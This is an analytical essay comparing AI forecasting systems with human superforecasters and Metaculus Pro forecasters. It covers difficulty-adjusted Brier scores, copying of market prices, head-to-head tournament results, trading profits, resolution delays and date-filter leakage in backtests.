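A new system first appears on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, once at least 225 of them have resolved. This usually takes about ten days. After 50 days the system moves to the tournament leaderboard, where dataset and market questions each count for half the score. Entrants there may use web search, combine several models or train their own. A separate baseline leaderboard ranks models tested without tools or market prices.

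### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A raw Brier score depends on how predictable the events were, so it can't fairly compare people who forecast in 2024 with systems that forecast in 2026. ForecastBench therefore uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For a market question, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts that from the forecaster's own squared error. If p is the forecast, m the market price and o the outcome (1 or 0), the adjusted score is

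(p − o)² − (m − o)².

A negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose a superforecaster answered only question 1 and an AI system answered only question 2.

| | Market price | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast's Brier score | Price's Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster, question 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| AI system, question 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |

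The superforecaster improved on the market price for a question that was hard for the market, while the AI system did worse than the price on an easy one, even though its raw score was far better. ForecastBench then adds the average difficulty of all market questions to both results so that they resemble ordinary Brier scores. Here the average is 0.185, which gives 0.075 for the superforecaster and 0.215 for the AI system.

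The real figures for the superforecasters come from 57 resolved market questions. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, Dominus (2026) calculates that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on those questions and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the scores of forecasters who answered both sets. It treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise. Suppose the two questions above had no price, but an older model answered both and scored 0.30 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The superforecaster did 0.05 better than the older model and the AI system did 0.01 better, so the superforecaster is ahead by 0.04. The actual estimate uses many forecasters and hundreds of questions, which averages out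 much of the noise.

This method's weakness is that the linking models change too. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so comparing them depended entirely on intermediate models. As older models drop out, the comparison needs more links. If each link adds an independent error of the same size, four links produce twice the error of one.

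ForecastBench's difficulty estimates may also favor newer systems. A model without access to news gets worse at forecasting as its training data ages, which makes later questions look harder than they are. ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff, which reduces the bias but may not remove it.

The institute tested the whole procedure on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking correlated 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for a ranking by raw Brier scores. That is good evidence for adjusting the scores, even if the adjustment is imperfect.

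### The results from 2024 to July 2026

Superforecasters and AI systems have answered the same ForecastBench questions only once, in 2024. Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters beat the best model on a set of 200 questions (p < 0.001). In the October 2025 update, the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

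The institute then opened the tournament to outside teams. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reported that two of these teams, xAI and Cassi, were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. xAI gave search tools and a programming environment to a preview of its Grok 4.20 model, and averaged eight of the model's forecasts. The company Cassi built a more elaborate system that divided a question into smaller ones, searched for recent news, collected forecasts from several models and used another model to reconcile them.

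The institute changed its scale in March. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

A perfect forecaster scores 100% on the index, and someone who always answers 50% scores 50%. The superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. Kučinskas and colleagues claimed that the index was a proper scoring rule, then withdrew the claim after two readers objected. On a single event with a true chance of 70%, an honest forecast has an expected index of 58%, while a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70%. This incentive to exaggerate almost disappears over hundreds of questions, and the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier scores.

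Published scores can also change without new forecasts, because the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back changes. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. The changing average also makes ratios of scores misleading. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted the market scores to 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and concluded that the AI system's error was about 50% larger. By August the average difficulty had risen by 37%, so the same difference of 0.020 would have made the AI system's error only a third larger.

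AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. On the tournament leaderboard, Cassi's system had passed the superforecaster median on market questions, and several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall.

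This was earlier than the institute had expected. In October it had extended a straight line through past scores and projected parity in November 2026. In March the same method projected parity in March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the Brier Index. These two dates came from the same forecasts, so the method was sensitive to the choice of scale, though its 95% intervals were wide enough to include July 2026.

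### Why failing to find a difference does not show equality

The institute tested whether each system's result was compatible with accuracy equal to the superforecasters'. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 14% of the time. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but they don't rule out a real gap.

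With roughly normal errors, a p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors. The 95% interval runs from 0.9 standard errors in the opposite direction to 3 in the same direction. If a system were truly worse by 1.5 standard errors, a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold would detect the difference only 44% of the time. With fewer resolved questions, the test would miss real differences more often, making it easier to call a system "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters.

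To show parity, the institute would have to choose a margin beforehand, say 0.01 on the Brier scale, and find that the whole confidence interval for the difference in scores lies within it. Dominus's figures allow a rough check for market questions. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters' is −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 overall in October 2025, when the institute still considered them ahead.

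Waiting for more AI forecasts to resolve would reduce the uncertainty only a little. Even if Cassi's accuracy were known exactly, the superforecasters' 57 questions would still leave a margin of error of about 0.017 either way. The institute describes its results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better, which seems a fair best guess.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also found that the gap between professionals and AI systems answering the same live questions on Metaculus was too small to distinguish from zero. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claims parity too, but its evidence is weaker because it used ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, and *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept it as conclusive.

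### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI outperforms superforecasters. Its criticisms still deserve attention because most concern the comparison's design, which anyone can check.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has not changed since 2024. The age of the forecasts doesn't in itself make the superforecasters look worse, since ForecastBench scored them against the events they were predicting. But their advantage over the market may be different now from what it was in 2024. If market prices have since become more accurate, the same adjusted score is harder to achieve in 2026, and the comparison understates the AI systems' performance. On the other hand, superforecasters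 can now use AI systems themselves, and Good Judgment says it does so throughout its work. The institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

The mix of questions in 2024 does not appear to have favoured the superforecasters. If anything, it counted slightly against them, since correcting for it improves their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best against the market when the price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions would have helped them. Instead, they had more questions than usual with prices moderately far from 50% and fewer with prices near 0% or 100%, and the two differences nearly cancelled.

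Good Judgment also objects to how the superforecasters worked. They answered many questions in a short time, largely alone and with little chance to update, and each question received about eight forecasts on average. Good Judgment's clients typically get at least 16 superforecasters per question, who discuss their reasoning and revise their forecasts as news arrives. This objection is strong because the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat people working alone. The July result concerns the median of a small group of individuals, and a deliberating team would probably have done better.

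A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post on the Effective Altruism Forum made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair. This was a reasonable point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to the leading systems of 2026, since xAI averaged several forecasts and Cassi combined several models.

The third objection is that the questions favour looking up data. Good Judgment describes some market questions as dataset questions in disguise, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo. But a question that a sports database can settle afterwards may still take judgment to forecast, since nobody can look up beforehand who will be injured or left out of the team. Good Judgment is more convincing about the dataset questions, because AI developers can now study their templates and sources, which were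 new to the superforecasters in 2024. A system tuned to those templates may have learned a narrower skill than its score suggests.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what decision-makers ask about. It has only yes-or-no questions and no conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year earlier, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts in the field still thought the best superforecasters were better than AI systems at conditional questions.

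Good Judgment distrusts the preliminary leaderboard for a different reason. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median in March 2026, but three had fallen below it by April as more questions resolved. The institute says its analysis shows that early results are fairly stable. The three reversals are a reason to be cautious about that claim, though luck is unlikely to explain all 17 entries that were above the median in July.

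The institute promised new dataset questions and questions about numerical ranges for autumn 2026, along with the new superforecaster round. Good Judgment argues that a round with the old design would only start the same comparison over, and proposes an open competition in which both sides update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have chosen. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, accepts that AI systems are now close to skilled human forecasters, a year after he wrote that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so his interest is the opposite of Good Judgment's.

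### Copying the market price

Forecasters on the tournament leaderboard can get a respectable score on market questions by repeating the price they are shown. GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. In the October 2025 update, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point.

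Some of the correlation would exist without copying, because about half of all market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would agree with the market on most of these. The exact matches are stronger evidence of copying because they are harder to explain any other way.

The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. Dominus used these runs to estimate how much seeing the price improves a model's score, and also calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price as the forecast. The figures are for market questions in August 2026.

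| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submits the price shown, which is ten days old | 70.9 |
| Submits the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The institute's models did barely better than someone who always answers 50% when they weren't given market prices. They improved greatly when they were given the prices, but would have done better still by copying those prices unchanged. Copying the prices would have equalled or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard.

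Dominus then tested each of 527 entries, including older versions and entries not on the published leaderboard, against the price on the due date. He resampled each entry's resolved questions 2,000 times to estimate how much its average adjusted score might vary by chance. After adjusting for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

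The allowance matters because some forecasters will beat the market by luck if enough of them try. Without it, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market price. Dominus considers it fair to read these two results without the allowance, because the institute and Good Judgment had already singled them out. This is right for the superforecasters, who were selected based on earlier tournaments. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had scored well on largely the same questions. Dominus counts 90 entries that could plausibly have no real advantage or disadvantage. The chance that at least one of 90 such entries would reach p = 0.004 by luck is up to about 30%.

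The superforecasters also saw a market price for each of their 90 market questions, and one superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Comparing them with Cassi is therefore fairer than comparing GPT-4.5's score with an unaided forecast would be. But Cassi may have used more recent prices. Its system searches for current information, and in January its developers described an extra step in which a model reviews any forecast that differs a lot from the market price. Over 3,175 questions, the price on the due date scored 0.0076 better than the price from ten days earlier. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters was 0.0047, so a more recent price could account for all of it. Outside teams don't publish enough about their systems to show whether it does.

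Copying the market price also makes a good score harder to interpret. Suppose the price is always 10 percentage points away from the true chance, too high as often as too low. A forecaster who copies it gets an average penalty of 0.1², or 0.01, on top of the unavoidable part of the Brier score. A second forecaster who never sees the price but makes independent errors of the same size gets the same penalty. Averaging the copier's forecasts with the price changes nothing, but averaging the second forecaster's with the price halves the penalty to 0.005, because the errors cancel half the time. Only the second forecaster adds information to the price, even though both have the same score.

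*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tried to measure this contribution across 25 ForecastBench rounds. Leading models added almost nothing to the price, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round they took part in. The company Vaticinus published the study without peer review, and a single human round is weak evidence for such a large ratio. Still, the finding agrees with Dominus's about most entries.

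Judging by the market scores so far, Cassi may be as good as the superforecasters of 2024 at improving on a market price. That is enough for someone who wants the best available probability on a question with an active market. It is weaker evidence of superior judgment, and many of the questions that governments and companies pay forecasters to answer have no market. Cassi's January entry scored nearly 0.01 better overall than a version without the step that compares forecasts with prices. That difference is more than half of Cassi's 0.017 gap to the superforecasters at the time, so Cassi would probably do worse without a price. Dataset questions avoid this problem because they have no market prices, but they are also where the AI systems' advantage in handling data matters most.

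### Federal Reserve decisions

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, starting with November 2024. The comparison was a backtest, with controls meant to keep later knowledge from the AI system. As Good Judgment describes the results, the AI system was about as accurate as the market, and its explanations show that this was because it relied on market probabilities. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, it based its estimate on Polymarket and on CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from the prices of interest-rate futures. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet recognise where the market was wrong.

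Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI system's was briefly below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters' Brier score for that decision was zero, and the market's would be 0.0049 if its estimate was 93%. If the Fed had left rates alone, the superforecasters would have scored 1 and the market 0.865, a gap large enough to cancel the superforecasters' advantage from about 28 decisions like this one. The Fed usually makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers only about a dozen, far too few to show whether such confidence is justified.

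Good Judgment also says that an AI system anchored to market prices must change its forecast whenever the market moves, but this is true only of a system that copies the price. A system can start from the price and adjust it, and Cassi's score on ForecastBench suggests, though it doesn't prove, that such adjustments can improve forecasts.

Some newer evidence suggests that superforecasters can beat a prediction market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (November 2026) reported a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, assuming the Democrat won the undecided Alaska race. The two sides favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Iowa accounts for about two fifths of the gap in scores. The comparison did not include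 an AI system.

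## AI systems and professional forecasters on Metaculus

On the forecasting site Metaculus, AI systems and skilled people regularly answer the same questions at the same time, which they have done only once on ForecastBench. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a new version of its AI benchmark. It has a leaderboard of standard AI models, tournaments for bots with $175,000 a year in prizes, and a human baseline that includes Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records. The bots are programs that use one or more AI models to research questions and submit forecasts automatically. In each of the two 2026 seasons reported so far, a team of ten Pros finished ahead of a team of ten bots, but by a margin too small to distinguish from zero.

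### How the tournaments work

Wilson's analysis for Metaculus, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), covers the season from 7 January to 15 April 2026. That season, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and more than a third of the bots were Metaculus's own. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, drawn mostly at random from each week's schedule. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

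The Pros had three days to forecast each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period. Both sides finished at the same time, so neither could use later news than the other. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, although a bot that searched the web could still have found a prediction market's price for a similar question.

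This human baseline is stronger than ForecastBench's and has much of what Good Judgment asked for, since the Pros forecast live and exchange arguments.

Metaculus forms the bot team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that the Pros never see. If it used the questions that the Pros also answer, it would partly be picking bots that had been lucky on them. Suppose 100 bots are equally skilled, their luck is independent, and each one's average score has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is realistic for 99 questions. The ten highest scores would then average about 6 points above the bots' true level, several times the Pros' margin in spring. Under this rule, a bot called cassi missed the team even though it came sixth over all 297 questions.

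### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

Metaculus scores forecasts with logarithms instead of squared errors. If a forecaster gave probability p to what actually happened, and the n other forecasters gave it p₁, p₂ and so on, her peer score is

(100 / n) × Σ ln(p / pᵢ).

Suppose three forecasters give an event 80%, 50% and 40%, and it happens. The first gets a peer score of 100 × [ln(0.8/0.5) + ln(0.8/0.4)] / 2, which is 58. The others get −12 and −46. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a forecaster gains nothing from an easy question that everyone else got right.

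A head-to-head score applies the same idea to two teams:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bot team says 60% and the Pro team 80%, the bots score −29 if the event happens and +69 if it does not. If the true chance is 80%, the bots lose about 9 points on average.

By the same formula, if every event had an 80% chance and the Pros always forecast 80%, an average score of −20 would correspond to bots that always forecast 49%, and −1.25 to bots that always forecast 73%.

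Logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If the Pros give an event a 90% chance, the bots give it 99%, and it doesn't happen, the bots lose 230 points. Over 99 questions, that one mistake lowers their average by 2.3 points.

### Results from 2024 to summer 2026

The scores below are averages per question, and negative numbers mean that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
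|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The first four seasons show no clear trend, and Metaculus notes that a constant true score of −15 would fit all of them. The jump to −1.25 is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The series has no comparison with Pros between mid-2025 and January 2026, so it can't show whether the bots improved gradually or suddenly.

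Some of the narrowing could come from changes in the questions. Scores varied less than half as much from question to question in spring 2026 as in Q2 2025. This could be because the bots stopped making large errors or because the questions left less room for disagreement.

Wilson reported the summer result on 1 December 2026, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is derived from this p-value. It is wider than the spring interval, so the smaller gap in summer is not stronger evidence that the teams are equal. There is also no good evidence that the bots improved between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

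In spring the Pros had the better score on 64% of the shared questions, but the two groups' average scores were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were larger. Counting wins rewards exaggeration, so the 64% doesn't show that the Pros were well ahead. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 90% beats one who says 80% four times out of five, but scores 4.4 points lower per question on average.

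In spring, the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric questions. A year earlier, it had trailed by at least 14 points on all three types. Only nine questions were multiple choice, and Metaculus advises against giving the breakdown by question type much weight.

The interface may also explain part of the bots' lead on numeric questions. Forecasters answer these questions with a whole probability curve. Bots submit the curve as data, while people have to set it by hand. On questions whose answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of the answer. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within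 the permitted range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst forecasts. The website also prevents people from making such forecasts, but a skilled person would rarely try.

### Individual bots and larger teams

Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually on the shared questions. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. The best Pro averaged 25.3 peer points per question, compared with 20.5 for the top bot, GreeneiBot2, and 18.6 for the lowest-ranked Pro. In summer, the Pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten.

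This ranking uses total points, which favours forecasters who answered every question. Most of the Pros answered all 99 questions in spring, while several bots missed some because of technical failures or late entry. Preseen-Chestnut, for example, averaged 23.2 points on the 71 questions it answered. It ranked 15th by total points but would have ranked fifth by average, although answering the questions it missed might have lowered that average.

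Pooling helped the bots up to a point. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until scores levelled off at about 50 bots. In the summer figures, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A median follows the majority, so weak bots can outvote strong ones. If two strong bots say 80% and three weak ones say 55%, the team's forecast is 55%. Many of the weaker bots were Metaculus's own, which used the same prompt and often the same news service, so they probably made many of the same errors.

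Pooling may also explain why the teams were so close in spring even though the individual Pros were clearly ahead. The Pros could read one another's forecasts before submitting their own. If their forecasts converged, taking a median would have helped them less than it helped the bots, which worked separately.

The Pros' lead nearly disappeared sooner than Metaculus had projected. At the launch in February, Metaculus expected AI to surpass the Pros by mid-2027. It extrapolated from the scores of standard models with a fixed prompt, whereas the team's bots add specialised software to the models. This software now makes a larger difference. Metaculus's best fixed-prompt bot came second in Q2 2025 and 18th in spring 2026.

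The bot team and the professional forecasters may be nearly equal because both are close to the limit of possible accuracy, or because the bots are passing the human level as they improve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and that good human forecasters are already near the limit. If they are right, the bot team's score should stay close to zero, but if the bots are still improving, it should soon become clearly positive. The change in the score from −1.25 to −0.26 fits both explanations.

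### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions in which people and bots compete individually. Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth that autumn. In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot from Preseen came third behind two people. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%.

The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system took first place for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning system. He estimates that it took him less than 150 hours, and he spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. He finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

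In November, Astral Codex Ten cited the Cup and ForecastBench for the claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance. The comparison with Pro forecasters is consistent with "equal" but doesn't support "beat".

### Why the Cup and the Pro comparison can disagree

The Cup attracts hundreds of entrants, and the people among them are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Pro comparison compares the pooled forecast of ten people chosen for their track records with the bots' pooled forecast. A bot can therefore win the Cup without being more accurate than the typical Pro, let alone a team of them.

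The Cup also rewards frequent updating, because its points go to those who are closest to the answer for longest. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, news on day 40 justifies moving from 50% to 95%, and the event happens. If a bot updates that day and a person updates a week later, the bot is ahead by 100 × ln(0.95/0.5), or 64 points, for those seven days, which adds 4.5 points to its score for the whole question. The bot gains these points only because it checked the news sooner, since both forecasters drew the same conclusion. The Pro comparison scores only the forecasts standing when the question closes, so this advantage disappears.

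Another difference is that entrants in the Cup can see the community prediction once Metaculus reveals it. This is a median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus says the median has ranked among the top ten on the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. A bot can therefore place well by staying close to it, like the ForecastBench systems that copy the market price. People can do the same, but a bot can check the median every hour.

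Finally, with only about fifty questions, luck has a large influence on who comes first out of hundreds. Midway through the summer Cup, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. Luck alone doesn't justify dismissing the result, since it affects people and bots alike, and bots took three of the top five places. But the bots were competing against whoever happened to enter. Robert de Neufville wrote in his newsletter Telling the Future (August 2026) that the AI systems' Cup placings were "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". His caution is more persuasive because he works with Preseen.

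### Judgment or volume of research

The strongest bots do a great deal of research. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several news and web searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question, and combines the forecasts from several runs. Other developers use models from different companies to investigate separate parts of a question and debate the answer. An accurate forecast from such a system could reflect good judgment about the evidence, or more evidence than a person would have time to collect.

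De Neufville thinks AI systems' judgment is generally worse than people's, but that judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do the analysis. He estimates that a language model does in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He also lists weaknesses in AI systems that look like failures of judgment, such as overconfident reasoning and missed connections.

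Surveys of bot makers offer some support. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that prize winners used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for non-winners. However, a developer who connects a second source is probably more careful in other ways. In the spring survey, none of the 33 features tested had a statistically significant link with performance after correction for the number of tests.

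A controlled comparison suggests that a bot's performance depends on how it uses the information it finds, as well as how much it finds. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots with the same prompt. Both bots in a pair used the same model, one at a standard level of reasoning and the other at a higher level. The bot with the higher level won in all eight pairs, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time if the pairs were independent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the pairs answered the same questions. With GPT-5.1, the bot that reasoned more averaged 11.3 points and the other averaged 4.6, although both got their news from the same service.

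A more direct test would give the Pros a bot's complete research notes and check whether their forecasts became more accurate than the bot's. This would come closer to Meehl's requirement that both sides have the same information. At present each side finds its own information, and some forecasters already use AI for research, so the human baseline may partly reflect research done by AI. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, says he treats his company's system like another professional whose forecast helps him improve his own.

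The distinction may hardly matter to someone buying a forecast. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and takes a week, while the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. But a tie between a well-researched forecast and a less thoroughly researched one is not enough to show that AI has better judgment than experts.

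### Trading profits

Developers also point to money their systems have made. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. FutureSearch's portfolio there started at $100,000 and grew by 6% between June and early September.

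Profits are weak evidence that a system forecasts better than experts, even though they depend on real outcomes and a trader has to beat prices set by other people with money at stake. One reason is that the successes that become news come from a very large number of attempts. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes almost 16 doublings. If 65,536 people each started with $35 and staked everything on 16 fair coin tosses in a row, on average one of them would finish with about $2.3 million. Summer's record is probably not luck of this kind, but nobody chose him for study before the results were in, and the total does not show how many separate bets produced it.

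Even a real edge could come from placing more bets rather than making better forecasts. A trader whose money grows by 1% per bet gets from $35 to $1.94 million in about 1,100 bets, or five a day for seven months. A person who needs several hours to research each market could not bet that often, even if her forecasts were just as accurate. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument about speed and diligence, and adds that Preseen's trader did not expect to repeat his success because his AI had already taken most of the easy money. If so, the profits partly reflect how many mispriced markets were available and who reached them first.

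There is also no human baseline. A profit on Kalshi shows that a trader did better than the people on the other side of the bets, many of whom may be casual gamblers, but it doesn't show how an expert would have priced the same events. FutureSearch's 6% is even harder to interpret because a few large bets could account for it. Trading profit and tournament rank can also differ sharply for the same company. Preseen had by far the larger reported profit but finished outside the top five in the summer Cup, while FutureSearch came fifth.

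## Delay between prediction and outcome

AI models change while testers wait for outcomes. In the spring 2026 tournament, bots and professional forecasters made forecasts from 7 January to 15 April about events that resolved by the end of May. Metaculus had published its comparison of the two groups by 9 September, eight months after the first forecast.

Some of the models were out of date before the tournament ended. Metaculus left its own bots unchanged all season, and the best of them used GPT-5.1. Outside developers could switch models mid-season, and nine of the ten most successful developers in Metaculus's survey reported using GPT-5.4. By November, *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, was comparing GPT-5.6 Terra with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

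Analysis of the results accounts for part of the delay. In 2025, Metaculus announced the winners of its second-quarter bot tournament on 14 August but didn't publish the comparison with professionals until 26 October. Metaculus also runs a continuously updated leaderboard, which reduces this part of the delay, but a new model appears on it only after accumulating enough forecasts.

The delay matters more when the systems are improving quickly. The bot team gained about 19 points on the professionals in the roughly nine months before spring 2026, or about two points a month. At that rate, a result published five months after the last forecast would be about ten points out of date, though progress may not stay that fast.

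### From one week to several decades

The delay depends on the question and can last years. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI system built by FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance, and nobody can score that estimate for about 14 years.

| Prediction | Longest wait for the result |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench dataset question, shortest horizon | 7 days |
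| Question in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament | about 5 months |
| Protein structure in CASP17 | about 7 months |
| ForecastBench dataset question, longest horizon | 10 years |
| Whether the rate of colds halves by 2040 | about 14 years |

In CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, proteins already have their shapes when predictors start work, so the delay comes from laboratory work and the contest's schedule. More money or better instruments could shorten that delay, but they can't shorten the wait for an event in 2040.

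Even when testers ask long-term questions, they mostly score short-term ones. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting system on 200 ForecastBench dataset questions from October and November 2025. The horizons ran from a week to ten years, but by April 2026 only those of 7, 30 and 90 days had resolved, which left about three outcomes per question. Astral Codex Ten observes that prediction markets also favor short-term questions, because bettors don't want to wait fifty years for their money. Most of the evidence that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters therefore covers forecasts only a few months ahead.

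### How backtests leak

Backtests avoid the wait, but they usually rely on a date filter to keep later information out of the system's web searches. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often such filters fail. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched Google with results limited to dates before the question opened. A language model then checked the nearly 39,000 resulting pages for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

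Some pages had changed since publication. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Other pages had new material next to the old text, such as a 2016 article with a link to a story about a launch in December 2023. Some pages were wrongly dated, including one supposedly last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page could also reveal the answer by omission. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which almost answers a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024.

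El Lahib and colleagues then gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. The clean pages made almost no difference, so nearly all the improvement came from leakage. The effect on an ordinary backtest would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer. If the score improved this much on 41% of questions and not at all on the rest, the average would fall from 0.24 to about 0.19.

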